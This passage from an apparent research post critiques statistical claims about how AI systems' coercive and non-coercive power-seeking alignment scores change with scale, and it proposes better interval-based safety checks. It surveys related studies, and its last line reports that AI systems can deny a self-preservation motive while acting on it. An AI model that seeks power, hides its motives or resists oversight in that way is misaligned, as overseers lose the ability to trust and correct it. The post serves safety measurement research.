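Only the coercive trend is clearly different from zero. Mazeika and colleagues write that non-coercive alignment "does not increase or decrease with scale", but the data are compatible with a moderate decrease or a fairly strong increase. They also state in the main text that the correlation with fitness increases at higher scales, but the interval from −0.23 to 0.56 includes zero, so it doesn't support that claim.

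As with the trends in accuracy and discounting, the intervals for 23 systems are too narrow because many of the systems are related. Of the 33 systems the paper lists, 23 are versions of Llama or Qwen, and systems from one developer are likely to share quirks in how they respond to outcomes about power. Mazeika and colleagues also found that utilities become more similar as capability rises, even across developers. Several capable systems with low coercive scores may therefore be closer to one independent observation than to several.

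The coercive trend would stay distinguishable from zero as long as the systems provided as much information as at least ten independent ones, which is plausible but not certain. Computing the trend separately within each model family would be a good check. Qwen2.5, for example, comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. If coercive scores fall with size in Qwen, Llama and Gemma alike, differences between developers can't explain the trend.

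Each capable system with a high coercive score needs its own interval. If 23 systems all had a true score of zero and independent errors, there would be a 44% chance that at least one had a 95% interval entirely above zero. A single exception may therefore be a false alarm, so researchers should measure that system again on new outcomes before drawing conclusions about it.

### Newer studies measure related things

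Several studies from 2025 and 2026 make similar measurements, but none repeats this one. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much AI systems help users who want to shift power, and explicitly does not measure whether the systems seek power for themselves. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard records which of two people, companies or countries newer systems would rather see gain influence, so it also concerns power for others. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranks the values of AI systems using dilemmas, some of which involve power-seeking. Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to outcomes about AI agency and self-preservation, but their results concern ranks and exchange rates.

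*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* has the most similar design, since it correlates labels with preferences for systems from late 2025. All 22 systems opposed becoming "more power-seeking". This is weak evidence about power, because they also opposed becoming more anxious, imprecise and inarticulate. None of these studies recomputes the coercive and non-coercive scores, so the published scores apply only to systems from 2024 and earlier.

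### When an interval includes zero

For xAI's Grok 4.1, *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* found a correlation of 0.037 between the alignment labels and the system's preferences, which the post describes as "essentially zero". This was calculated from about 1,700 answers, which gives an interval from −0.01 to 0.08. But many answers repeat the same question, and the post acknowledges that the independent unit is the combination of trait and direction. There are 346 of these combinations, which gives an interval from −0.07 to 0.14. Both intervals exclude a strong association, so it is fair to call the correlation close to zero.

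The interval for the non-coercive trend in *Utility Engineering* also includes zero, but it extends to 0.51. If the true correlation were 0.40, a study of 23 independent systems would fail to detect it more than half the time. A reader interested in safety can conclude that the study found no clear trend and that a very strong one is unlikely, but not that non-coercive alignment stays the same as systems become more capable. Even with an observed correlation of exactly zero, narrowing the interval to between −0.2 and 0.2 would take about 97 independent systems.

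For safety, the upper end of the interval matters most. Researchers can decide in advance on the highest acceptable power-alignment score, then check whether the whole interval is below it. If the limit is 0.2, a score of 0.05 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.09 passes, even though it differs significantly from zero. The same score with an interval from −0.23 to 0.32 fails, because the study was too small to rule out a score above 0.2.

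Even a precise score of zero would not rule out a dangerous preference, because the score averages over the whole list. Suppose one of 500 outcomes gives an AI far more power than the others, and its label is three standard deviations above the mean. If that outcome's utility rose by three standard deviations, the score would increase by only about 0.02. Researchers should therefore also report the utilities of the most powerful outcomes separately, as differences from the reference.

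A score based on stated choices may also fail to match behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that AI systems can deny a motive to preserve themselves while acting on it.
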